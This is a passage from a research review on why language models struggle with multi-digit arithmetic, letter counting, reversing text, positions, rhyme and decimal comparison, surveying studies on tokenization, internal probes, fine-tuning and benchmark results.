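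Bai and colleagues trained very small, two-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, to find out what the successful networks had learned. With standard training on questions and answers, the networks got less than 1% of problems right, and with the implicit method they got 100%. A twelve-layer network with standard training did no better than the two-layer one. In all these experiments, numbers were written with the ones digit first, so digit order can't have caused the failure.

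The network with standard training got about 81% of individual digits right but almost never got a whole answer right. It quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but never the four in the middle, which depend on many products and carries. The implicit network learned to store these products. Its first layer combined pairs of digits and kept the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collected the ones needed for the next digit.

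To test this explanation, Bai and colleagues gave a network with standard training some help. They added a second training goal, which was to predict the running sum for each digit, meaning its products plus the incoming carry. For 127 × 82, these are the numbers 14, 61, 24, 10 and 1 in the table above. The full quantity that training minimised was

L = L_LM + λ · L_aux

where L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next token, L_aux is the average squared error in the running sums, and λ sets how much the second goal counts. The two-layer network then reached 99% without ever training on written steps. This is good evidence that it had enough capacity all along and that ordinary training had failed to find the solution.

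The figure of less than 1% is specific to the setup Bai and colleagues used, in which networks were trained from scratch on 80,800 examples. Deng and colleagues used ten times as many examples and a pretrained model, and got 29% on the same task with standard training. GPT-2 Medium got 76% in the 2023 experiments, and a mathematics model with two billion weights got 95%. More data and larger models clearly help, though they seem an inefficient way to teach something that a model can learn from a short extra signal.

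The University of Chicago's press article *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* claims that "even state-of-the-art systems fail" at four-digit multiplication, but supports this with results for networks of two to twelve layers. OpenAI's reasoning models were already multiplying seven-digit numbers in May 2025, months before Bai and colleagues' paper appeared. Bai and colleagues mention in a footnote that some commercial models can do multi-digit multiplication, possibly with tools.

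Bai and colleagues attribute the failure at multiplication to long-range dependencies, meaning that a digit of the answer depends on digits far away in the text. In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) disputes this, arguing that the dependencies come from writing the problem in a single row and processing it with a transformer. A child doing long multiplication on paper works with only a few neighbouring digits at a time.

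Wei's demonstration multiplies binary numbers on a grid, where the cell in row i and column j holds the product of digit i of one number and digit j of the other. At each step, values move diagonally towards one column, and carries in that column move to the next cell. A network with only 321 adjustable weights learned this rule from numbers two to six binary digits long. It then solved every test problem, with numbers up to 4,096 binary digits long (about 1,233 decimal digits). Transformers given the same grid learned single steps perfectly but failed when repeating them on larger grids.

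This is a strong result about layout, but the grid made the task much easier. It contained all the digit products from the start, and the training data gave the correct next state for every step. The network only had to learn to shift, add and carry in binary. Wei's argument is also easier to reconcile with Bai and colleagues than its tone suggests, because both find that a standard transformer given a row of digits does not learn the method by itself. A chatbot developer can't replace the row of text with a grid, but can train the model to write many small steps, and Wei accepts that this removes part of the mismatch.

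### Multiplication from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5

Yuntian Deng, who developed implicit chain of thought, also tested commercial models. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), he reported that GPT-4o had trouble with four-digit multiplication, while o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, had trouble beyond nine digits. He pointed out that a high-school student who can multiply nine-digit numbers can also multiply ten-digit ones, so o1 had apparently still not fully learned the general method.

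*LLM Mental Math* (2025) informally tested newer models on seven multiplication problems, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025 OpenAI's reasoning models solved the first six, and no model solved the last. In June 2026 GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each solved all seven in all five attempts, scoring 35 out of 35. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 30, and Amazon Nova 2 Lite scored 10.

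The improvement on the nine-digit product is less certain than these scores suggest. The exact answer, 121,932,631,112,635,269, is too large for JavaScript's ordinary numbers to store exactly, so the test's program rounded it in 2025 and may have marked correct answers wrong. The author corrected the expected value in 2026 but did not rerun the older models. The seven problems are also full of consecutive digits, and the last is a well-known curiosity, so a model could have memorised some answers. A model that is right only 70% of the time would also get five attempts in a row right about one time in six.

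Kreitner and colleagues' results are better evidence for the same trend because they come from 500 randomly generated problems per task. Like *LLM Mental Math*, they show that Google's models were behind OpenAI's best.

### Sums of a hundred digits

Addition is easier than multiplication, but models still fail at it if the numbers are long enough. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested seven models on adding pairs of random numbers with 1 to 100 digits, with 100 pairs for each length. The instruction "Write just the answer" ruled out written steps in the reply, but not necessarily the hidden reasoning of a model such as GPT-5.

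All the models without a code interpreter fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most already made some mistakes at 20 digits. GPT-5 was clearly the best, staying at roughly 70% or above at every length. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemma 3 27B all made many more mistakes. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures don't show how GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 would score.

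Most mistakes were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one of them were shifted sideways. The sum of 555555 and 123456 is 679011, but a model that shifts the first number one place to the left gets 5679006. In a close carry error, the model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. According to Wen and colleagues, a little noise changes the digit in these borderline cases. Together the two kinds accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

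Misalignment was again related to tokenization. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 typically slipped by three places, the length of their number tokens, while the Gemini and Gemma models, with single-digit tokens, slipped by one. GPT-5 did noticeably better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no shorter token at the end. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall. Kreitner and colleagues found that single-digit tokens help small models multiply, but in very long sums they may give the model more tokens to keep aligned.

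Close carries followed a simple pattern. Suppose that a model gets each one wrong with probability p, regardless of what happened at the others. Its chance of getting a whole sum right, as far as carries are concerned, is then

P(correct) = (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of close carries. For random digits, about 19% of columns are close carries. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 10 add up to 9 and 9 add up to 10, and the share stays the same when a carry comes in from the right, since 9 pairs add up to 8 and 10 to 9.

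A sum of two 40-digit numbers therefore has about 7.6 close carries. If the model gets 1% of them wrong, its chance of a correct answer is 0.99^7.6, or about 93%. At 100 digits there are about 19 close carries and the chance falls to 83%, so a model can be very good at each step and still be unreliable on long problems. To reach 99% accuracy at 40 digits, the model could make only about one mistake per 760 close carries.

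Bie and colleagues tested this formula on sums with exactly 15 close carries, counting how many of those carries each AI model got right before its first mistake. The counts often matched the predictions closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, so the chance of an error isn't quite the same at every close carry. The formula also leaves out misalignment, which was the more common mistake for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

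### How complete the repair is

The weakness that came closest to collapsing was in adding numbers of up to nine digits. GPT-3 got about 90% of five-digit sums wrong in 2020, while the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 15.6% wrong with much longer numbers, or 1.1% when the numbers were written with commas. There is some evidence that developers targeted the weakness. In 2022, OpenAI replaced GPT-3's irregular number tokens in GPT-3.5 with a token for every string of one to three digits, and Singh and Strouse interpret such changes at several companies as attempts to control the problem. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3 in many other ways, so the tokenizer can't account for all of the improvement.

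Multiplication took longer. GPT-4o still struggled with four digits in 2024, two years after the change of tokenizer, and the large improvement came with reasoning models. GPT-5 scored 97.8% on random numbers, which is strong evidence against a patch or memorised answers. A hidden calculator is harder to rule out for a closed model. It is easier to rule out for GPT OSS 120B, which has public weights and scored 87.2%, far above what any model achieved without reasoning. Most of the errors have therefore gone, at least for the best reasoning models and numbers of up to about 15 digits. It is less clear that targeting was responsible, since training in reasoning covers much more than arithmetic.

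The improvement does not extend to models that answer with little or no reasoning, which still get products wrong that a schoolchild could work out on paper. GPT-5 fell to 14.2% when it had to answer almost at once, and in Sato's test, GPT-5.2 failed at 127 × 82 under similar conditions. Small models are weaker still. In October 2026, Bolton and colleagues reported that Qwen3.5-2B, answering directly, got 26.5% of three-digit products right, and Google's Gemma 4 E2B got 2.6%.

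The practical fix for very long numbers is to give the model a tool. In the test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution was the only system whose accuracy did not drop significantly as the numbers got longer, because it usually wrote a short Python program to do the addition. The model itself still lacks the skill, and the system made some mistakes, either because the model did not run a program or because it copied the program's answer incorrectly.

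## Counting letters in words

The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" had appeared on OpenAI's user forum by June 2024, but it became a widespread joke only in late August. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* quotes articles about it from TechCrunch on 27 August and Inc. a day later. The press was also reporting on an unreleased OpenAI model code-named Strawberry at the time, which added to the joke. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded by showing off the berries in his garden.

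OpenAI released its "Strawberry" model as o1 on 12 September 2024 (Axios, *OpenAI releases "Strawberry" model with better reasoning*, 2024). It was a reasoning model, so it could spell out a word before counting its letters. Many people assumed that the code name came from the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". Noam Brown of OpenAI denied this in a post that Willison (2024) reprints, calling it "a complete coincidence". If he is right, the code name is not evidence that OpenAI targeted letter counting, and o1 may have learned the skill from general training in working step by step.

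Spelling the word out helps only if it comes before the answer, because a wrong number at the start can influence the explanation that follows. Language Log's *The cosmic jam from whence it came* reprints a reply that a reader attributed to ChatGPT, with a warning that such examples may be faked. The reply begins with the claim that "strawberry" has two r's. It then lists all ten letters, correctly places r's at positions 3, 8 and 9, and still gives a total of two.

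### How often models miscounted

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model that summer, counted letters correctly in most words, though the joke gave the impression that chatbots could not do it at all. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2024) tested how often it miscounted a given letter in each of 500 words and found an error rate of 17.6%. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) found an error rate of 10.6% on the same kind of question. The CharBench benchmark draws on 175,000 strings of four to ten characters from ordinary text.

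Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?* They asked eight models to count every letter in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word wrong if any count was off. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and four models with 7 to 11 billion weights failed on 63 to 74%.

Most errors involved letters that occur more than once. The models usually recognised which letters a word contained but undercounted the repeated ones. A word's frequency on the web made almost no difference. "Strawberry", with its three r's, is therefore harder than most words, and GPT-4o's failure on it was a poor guide to its overall error rate.

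### Whether tokenization is the cause

GPT-4o's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", and the popular explanation is that the model miscounts the letters because it never receives them individually. The model also has to learn the same spelling many times, because adding capitals, spaces or punctuation to a word can change its tokens. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) lists variants of "strawberry" that GPT-4's tokenizer represents with 22 different tokens.

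Fu and colleagues doubt this explanation. They compared letters that occur twice within one token, like the r's in "berry", with letters that occur once in each of two tokens. The models made about as many errors on both, but they rarely missed a letter that occurred only once. Fu and colleagues conclude that the models could identify the letters but failed to add them up.

CharBench supports the same conclusion about counting. Uzan and Pinter measured how strongly properties of a word correlated with a correct answer, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.01 for the number of tokens in the word and −0.34 for the number of times the letter occurred. Models did much worse when they had to give the position of a letter. GPT-4o found the first occurrence of a letter in 64.7% of cases and the last in 63.1%, compared with 89.4% for counting. On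 the position tasks, the strongest correlation for GPT-4o was with the length of the token containing the letter, at about −0.25, so longer tokens seem to make it harder for the model to identify the order of their letters.

These correlations can't rule out a larger effect of tokenization. They compare words with few tokens and words with many, but the model receives all of these words as tokens, so a problem that tokenization causes for every word would hardly show up in the comparison. To find out whether tokenization causes errors, researchers have to change how the words are tokenized and test the model again.

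Xu and Ma did this by feeding models the individual letters of a word as separate tokens. Accuracy stayed about the same or fell, so they reject the popular explanation. Zhang, Cao and You (2024), in *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, reached the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, random strings of a's and b's. In one format the letters ran together, and in another, quotation marks and commas made each letter a separate token. They also varied whether the model had to answer at once or keep a running count in writing. The table gives its accuracy in counting the a's, with 1,000 strings for each range of lengths:

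| Letters in the string | Joined, direct answer | Joined, written steps | Separate, direct answer | Separate, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 | 30.1% | 45.7% | 50.7% | 96.8% |
| 20–30 | 15.1% | 9.1% | 15.8% | 81.6% |
| 30–40 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 7.9% | 56.1% |

On the longer strings, neither separating the letters nor having the model write out its steps helped much alone. With separate letters but no written steps, the model still had to do all the counting in a single pass. With written steps but joined letters, it counted step by step but misidentified the letters, and it did even worse on these strings than when it answered directly. All its errors on joined letters were undercounts, as expected if it was missing letters inside tokens.

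This largely explains the disagreement. Xu and Ma separated the letters without asking for written steps, which corresponds to the fourth column, where the gains were small for all but the shortest strings. Tokenization also probably causes fewer errors in ordinary words than in Zhang and colleagues' strings, because the model can recall how the tokens in ordinary words are spelled. Its training data contains "berry" and misspellings of it many times, but offers little chance to learn the spelling of a chunk like "abaa".

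Xu and Ma also tested two other common explanations. The first is that models have trained on too little text broken into letters. When Xu and Ma spelled out film reviews and Twitter messages letter by letter, models could still judge the mood of the text nearly as well as before. But models can do that by reassembling the words, without counting anything, so the result is weak evidence against the idea that they lack practice in counting. The second explanation, from a theoretical paper, is that transformers run out of capacity when a text contains many different letters. Xu and Ma found no link between errors and the number of different letters, but accuracy fell once words reached about ten letters.

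### Looking for the count inside the network

A model that knows how a word is spelled might work out the correct count and then fail to give it. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) looked for such counts in open models with 2 to 9 billion weights. The models had to complete sentences such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" with a single token. On a set of words for which one, two and three were equally common answers, most models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models that had not been further trained for conversation nearly always answered "1", and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly.

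The team trained probes to read the count from the network's internal state after each layer. A probe computes

z = Wh

where h is the list of numbers that the network holds for a token at that layer, W is a table of weights that the probe learns, and z contains one score for each possible count. The highest score is the probe's answer. No word appeared in both the training set and the test set. Reading from the last token of the word, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers, even when the model's own answer was wrong. At the end of the sentence, where the model has to answer, accuracy was lower. Some of the information had evidently failed to get there.

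Datta and colleagues next applied the network's output step to earlier layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped there. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer raised the probability of the default answer, "1", by about 30% at the expense of the correct count, an effect they call suppression. They averaged over roughly 100 cases in which the model answered wrongly, and in such cases the wrong answer has to overtake the correct one somewhere. The result therefore locates the error in the last layers but doesn't show that those layers generally suppress correct counts.

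Activation patching tests whether a part of the network influences the answer. Suppose that the model counts the a's in "apple", which has one, and then in "ada", which has two. The researchers rerun the "ada" question, but replace the internal state of one part of the network with its state from the "apple" run. If the answer moves back towards "1", that part carries relevant information. They measure the effect as

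P = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Here Δ is the model's preference for the "apple" answer over the likeliest wrong ones. The "clean" run is the ordinary "apple" run, the "corrupted" run is the ordinary "ada" run, and the "patched" run is the one with the replacement. If Δ were 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run (invented numbers), P would be 1.5/3, so this part would restore half of the preference. A negative P means the replacement made the answer worse.

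Datta and colleagues found no part of the models that specialised in carrying letter information to the end of the sentence, though many parts contributed a little. One part in the last layers of Qwen2.5-3B scored about −10 to −15%, which gives the suppression account some further support. They didn't test whether changing the late layers would make the models count correctly, which would be the most direct evidence.

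Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, cast doubt on how much such probes reveal. A word must be fairly long to contain the same letter three times, so a probe can predict the count partly from the word's length. In their first test, on 16 models, probes for the count beat simple predictions from the word's general properties in only two. They then rebuilt the test so that word length, repeated letters and the choice of letter no longer helped predict the count. Probes beat the simple predictions in at least 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points, and were still 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers. Even with these controls, then, the models hold some knowledge of the count that their answers don't show. Datta and colleagues balanced their words by count and not by length, so differences in word length may have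 inflated their figures.

*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) explains the failure differently, based mainly on counting things such as cats mentioned in a passage. Garcia found that the network stores the count in a form that the output step for digits barely responds to. Retraining only the part of that step that produces the digits 1 to 9 (36,864 weights in Qwen3-8B) raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among these digits. All earlier layers were unchanged, so usable information about the count must already have reached the end of the network. But when the model could write freely, it never gave the correct answer.

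A larger adjustment to the earlier layers, with 7.67 million trainable weights, did work in free writing, reaching 83.1% accuracy on a mixture of counting and addition. It may have improved the counting itself as well as the model's ability to output a count it already had. Garcia's starting figures also ranged from 0.1% to 38.8% across test formats, so the size of any improvement depends heavily on the format.

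Most of these findings make sense if a model can recall much of a word's spelling but can't reliably count the letters and output the total in a single pass. Writing out the steps avoids the problem. It is unclear whether the single pass fails because late layers override the count or because the output step can't use it. To settle the argument about tokenization, researchers could repeat Zhang and colleagues' four conditions on ordinary words matched for length and repeated letters. They could then change the late layers of the same models to see whether direct answers improve.

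### Spelling first, extra training and new embeddings

The simplest fix is to make the model reason before it answers. Xu and Ma tried several ways to do this, including an ordinary chain of thought and a majority vote over several attempts, and GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 82.4% to nearly 100%. Models with extra training in mathematics or programming were no better than general ones when they answered in the usual way. The programming models could write Python code that solved the problems perfectly, but they didn't do so unless told to.

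In the system prompt for Claude 3.7, Anthropic instructed the model to number each letter before answering a counting question, which is clear evidence of targeting. The instruction was gone from Claude 4's prompt, but Claude 4 still answered the "strawberry" question correctly. Drew Breunig, a writer who compared the two prompts, infers that Anthropic had replaced the instruction with training. That is plausible, but Claude 4 might instead have become better at counting through reasoning training that had nothing to do with letters.

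Fine-tuning can put the skill into the weights. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, trained GPT-4o on 7,790 words with the number of r's in each and tested it on another 7,790. The number of words it got wrong fell from 1,188 to 57, a 95% reduction. They also trained versions on a and on m, and tested each version on all three letters:

| Version of GPT-4o | Errors on r | Errors on a | Errors on m |
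|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.25% | 12.98% | 11.77% |
| Trained on r | 0.74% | 12.61% | 1.60% |
| Trained on a | 8.42% | 0.44% | 4.85% |
| Trained on m | 5.28% | 13.00% | 0.55% |

Conde and colleagues suggest that the model learned how many r's each token contains. That can't explain why training on r also removed 86% of the errors on m, since the training examples contained no counts of m. The model probably already had a lot of information about where the m's were and learned to use it, which fits the evidence of hidden counts. But training on r or m didn't improve counting of a, and nobody has explained why.

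Xu and Ma's fine-tuning of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had worse side effects, showing how easily training on one narrow task can damage other abilities. Training on letter counts with written reasoning raised the model's accuracy on that task from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and its scores on several general benchmarks dropped slightly.

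Rabe and colleagues changed what the network receives. In their design, the embedding of a token t combines the usual learned list of numbers with a summary of its spelling:

e(t) = ½ · [ e_token(t) + (1/α) · Σᵢ Rᵢ(bᵢ) ]

In this formula, bᵢ is an embedding for the i-th byte of the token (for English text, its i-th letter), Rᵢ marks that byte's position, and α keeps the two halves at a similar scale. The sum covers up to 16 bytes. Tokens such as "berry" and "Berry" therefore share part of their embedding, and the model no longer has to learn each spelling separately.

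The experiment compared two models trained from scratch on the same text, each with about 0.9 billion weights, one of which used the new embeddings. With them, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% on counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% on naming the letter at a given position. Neither model reversed any word correctly, and both usually repeated it forwards. A small model that answers directly therefore counts letters poorly even when the spelling is supplied. Better general performance is a stronger reason to adopt the design, which improved it as much as about 8% more training computation would. A developer would probably have to pretrain a new model to use it.

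### The reported relapses

In August 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, users reported that it counted three b's in "blueberry", which has two. In December, GPT-5.2 counted two r's in "strawberry", which has three. Both models came after o1, so OpenAI's models seemed to have lost a skill that o1 had.

More likely, the models answered without reasoning. At GPT-5's release, ChatGPT chose automatically between a fast version and one that reasoned for longer, and it may have sent short questions about a fruit to the fast version because they looked easy. Screenshots of wrong answers don't always show which version produced them. GPT-5.2 also failed on simple multiplication when it didn't write out the steps. In the "blueberry" case, GPT-5 may also have repeated the well-known correct answer to the "strawberry" question, since models usually undercount repeated letters and this count was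 too high. These anecdotes aren't a fair test, which would put the same questions to the model several times with reasoning off and several times with it on.

Rabe and colleagues found that by November 2025 leading models answered the standard "strawberry" question correctly, but small changes to it could still cause errors. Adding an extra r and a distracting parenthesis made Gemini answer incorrectly. They also present screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained recent models on the original question itself.

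### The repair under the five checks

After the April 2026 fix, ChatGPT still miscounted letters in "cranberry", which showed that the fix did not generalize to other words. Two other methods do work on new words, since GPT-4o got nearly all of them right when it reasoned before answering or after it was fine-tuned on the letter in question.

Models make more errors on longer inputs, even when they write out their steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, counted the a's correctly in 86.3% of unseparated strings of 10 to 20 letters, but in only 50.6% of those with 30 to 40. Separating the letters with commas raised accuracy on the longer strings to 91.4%. Zhang and colleagues ran these tests with tools switched off.

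The fix works least well when the model has little or no reasoning budget. The error rates for direct answers come mostly from 2024 models, and none of the studies that measured them covers the leading models of late 2026. *SyntaxBench* (2026) concerns the wider range of spelling tasks, such as recognising palindromes.

The letter-counting weakness therefore collapsed for models that spell the word out first, on single words of ordinary length. This happened quickly, as Xu and Ma's results appeared in October 2024, about four months after the complaint on OpenAI's forum. But GPT-4o could already count letters this way when the complaint appeared, and only had to be told to reason. For direct answers, the evidence up to April 2026 supports a specific fix for "strawberry" but not a general one.

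## Other failures that come from tokens

The tokenization that made models miscount the r's in "strawberry" should cause many other errors. A model that receives "berry" as a single token also lacks the letters it needs to reverse the word, find its fourth letter or work out what it rhymes with. Models now count the r's in "strawberry" mostly by spelling the word out first. In principle the same method should help with these other tasks, but it has helped a great deal with some and very little with others.

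### Reversing, retyping and encoding text

GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". Reversing the order of these tokens gives "berryawstr" instead of "yrrebwarts", so the model has to recall the letters of each token, reverse them all and find new tokens that spell the result. Rabe and colleagues trained a small model with spelling in its embeddings, but it still couldn't reverse words. They conclude that reversal requires a procedure as well as knowledge of the letters. This fits GPT-4's success with `.DefaultCellStyle` once it had written out the characters.

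Recognising palindromes, which read the same in both directions, is an easier version of the task. *SyntaxBench*, an October 2026 test of open models, found that reasoning had mixed effects on it. With no solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.5% right when it reasoned and 91.9% when it didn't. With four examples, it got 88.6% right with reasoning and 95.2% without, mainly because it rejected more genuine palindromes when it reasoned.

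*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) tested nine models on practical tasks that depend on individual characters but need little other reasoning. One task gives the model a record of someone's typing, including backspaces, and asks for the finished text. For example, typing "carx", a backspace and "t" gives "cart". The table compares GPT-4, from 2023, with GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025. For tasks with several parts, the token count is an average over all parts.

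| Task | GPT-4 correct | GPT-4 tokens | GPT-5 correct | GPT-5 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished text from keystrokes | 0% | 22 | 100% | 1,011 |
| Questions about a game map | 48% | 44 | 98% | 891 |
| Winner on a Gomoku board (rows and columns) | 36% | 472 | 97% | 11,618 |
| Path through a tree diagram | 27% | 90 | 97% | 1,409 |
| Ciphers | 25% | 554 | 40% | 10,103 |
| Tables with aligned columns | 21% | 418 | 36% | 9,981 |

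GPT-4 scored zero on keystrokes even though it could spell. It scored 90% on the opposite exercise, writing out how a word grows as someone types it ("p", "pe", "per" and so on). It could not carry out the deletions and put the remaining letters together in a short answer.

The cipher task uses Morse code and the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-5's 40% makes it look worse than it was, because a single wrong character anywhere in a passage counts as a failure. Hou and colleagues also measured similarity as

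similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer text)

where d is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the model's answer into the correct one. GPT-5 averaged 0.96, or about four such changes per hundred characters. A reader could make sense of most of its decoded messages, but a program that needs the exact text could not use them.

### Boards and tables drawn in text

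A grid drawn in text adds a problem of layout. Gomoku is a game in which five stones in a row win, and on a 15-by-15 board each row takes 15 characters plus a line break. The point directly below any other therefore comes exactly 16 characters later. If k is a character's position in the text, counted from zero, then

row = ⌊k / 16⌋ and column = k mod 16

A tokenizer that merges neighbouring stones into one token breaks this regularity, because the number of tokens in a row then depends on the pattern of stones.

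The board has three possible results (Black wins, White wins or neither), so GPT-4's 36% is about what guessing would give. DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, reached 53%, and its errors included misreading stones that shared a token. DeepSeek-R1, the same company's reasoning model, wrote the rows out stone by stone and reached 93%. In one case it used more than 12,000 tokens splitting up a single row.

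Drawing a table remains difficult even for reasoning models. To line up the columns, a model must calculate the exact length of every entry and add the right number of spaces, which tokenizers often merge into longer chunks. DeepSeek-R1 aligned only 23.9% of its tables, compared with 41.0% for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 got only 66% of the cell contents right, compared with 95% for GPT-4. Copying cells is easy, so incomplete or wrongly formatted answers probably explain some of GPT-5's low score.

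A model that accepts images can avoid the tokenizer's chunks if it receives the text as a picture. *ASCIIBench* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to identify drawings made of keyboard characters from four options. GPT-5-mini identified 61% when it received the characters and 77% when it received an image of them. For GPT-4o the difference was only two points, so tokens don't hinder every model equally. Answers were limited to 50 tokens, which left little room to write out a drawing row by row.

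### Finding a position

GPT-4o was much worse at locating a letter in a word than at counting letters. Locating characters is far harder in a long text, where small errors in the length of each token add up. *SyntaxBench* gave models a text of 200 to 500 words and two character positions, and asked for the exact string between them. The best of its eight open models, GPT-OSS-20B, got 27 of 400 right, or 6.75%. None of the other seven got more than 0.5%.

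These models had 2 to 32 billion weights. On short inputs, those with at least 27 billion scored 90% or more in 25 of 32 results across four tasks (giving a string's length, checking whether it contains a letter, spotting palindromes and picking the longest string). Their mistakes on length start with how tokenizers split words. Gemma4-31B, for example, counted eleven letters in the ten-letter word "undeclared", which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared". Random strings were usually as easy as English words of the same length or easier, even though they were new to the models, because tokenizers split them into tokens with fewer letters.

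Such errors compound. The English texts averaged 2,128 characters, so at four characters per token, the middle is about 266 tokens in. If a model misjudged the length of one token in a thousand, and the errors didn't cancel out, it would have a 77% chance of still having the right position at the middle. With one in a hundred, the chance would be 7%. These error rates are invented, but they show why a model can be good at single words and nearly useless at this task, which Python does with `text[i:j]`.

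*SyntaxBench* included no closed models and none with more than 32 billion weights, so its result doesn't show how well the leading models of late 2026 perform. Those models do have a related weakness when they answer without reasoning. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for the second-to-last letter of a list of four, such as "X, V, Z, Y", and it was wrong 27% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 also did worse when counting from the end of a list than from the start.

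Tokenization can't be hiding the letters here, because each letter in the list is its own token. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model marks each item with its place as it reads, which makes counting from the start easy, while counting from the end requires subtracting that place from the list's length. The results for Qwen3.5-9B fit this idea. With twenty letters, it nearly always gave the right length, but it found the letter at a given place 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and only 16.1% when counting from the end. Allowing up to 256 tokens of reasoning raised the average score of a larger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 63% to 94%, but didn't help the two smallest models.

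### Rhyme

Rhyme depends on sound, which neither tokens nor letters give directly. "Night" rhymes with "kite" despite the different spelling, while "cough" and "tough" look alike but don't rhyme. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, used probes to measure how much a network's internal state reveals about whether two words rhyme. They chose 200 rhyming pairs whose last three letters differ, so that spelling would not show the answer, and 200 pairs that don't rhyme, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

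The best probe on Llama 3.1 8B was 79.8% accurate. Putting slashes between the letters, which makes each letter a separate token, raised this to 85.1%, and the small GPT-2 improved from 66.2% to 79.1%. Grouping letters into tokens therefore hides some of the information, but the Llama probe still got about one pair in seven wrong when the letters were separated. Liao and Shi also fine-tuned models on phonetic spellings, which improved performance on three sound-related tasks but lowered scores on two general benchmarks by about one point each.

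Models that can partly recognise rhymes may still be unable to write them. *LLMs Got Rhythm?* (Chatzikyriakidis and Natsina, 2026) tested models on several types of Greek rhyme. Claude 4.5 identified 54% correctly with a chain of thought, but fewer than 4% of the poems that models wrote alone were valid. Adding a program that checked the sounds and sent faulty poems back raised the valid share to 73.1%. The test is demanding and covers only one language, but it gives no sign that rhyme was fixed along with letter counting.

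### Comparing 9.11 with 9.9

In a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Issue with Number Comparison in ChatGPT*, a user reports that the chatbot said 9.11 is greater than 9.9. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, attributes the error to the tokenizer, which splits 9.11 into "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 into "9", "." and "9". The model then compares the last tokens and ranks 9.11 higher because 11 is greater than 9.

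This can't be the whole explanation, because models that never receive "11" as a token make the same mistake. Qwen2.5 gives every digit its own token, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) confirms. Yet *Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2025) shows Qwen2.5-7B comparing 9.11 and 9.8 step by step and choosing 9.11 as the larger, "since 11 is greater than 8". The model read the digits correctly but applied the wrong rule, so working step by step didn't help. That rule is right for software versions and numbered chapters, where 9.11 comes after 9.8, so the model may have learned it from such text.

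In *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, Sandoval (2025) found further evidence against a purely token-based cause in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a token for "11". Asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, the model was always wrong when the prompt had the labels "Q:" and "A:", and always right in a plainer format. It also compared 8.7 with 8.12 correctly in both formats, although comparing the last tokens, 7 and 12, would have made 8.12 the larger.

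Sandoval then copied the output of one layer's attention, the part of a network that moves information between tokens, from the plain format into the failing one. For one of the two pairs of numbers that had failed, this corrected the answer every time, and the reverse swap produced the error. The network could evidently make the right comparison, but whether it did depended on the format. The repair didn't work for the other pair, so it may be specific to the numbers in the first.

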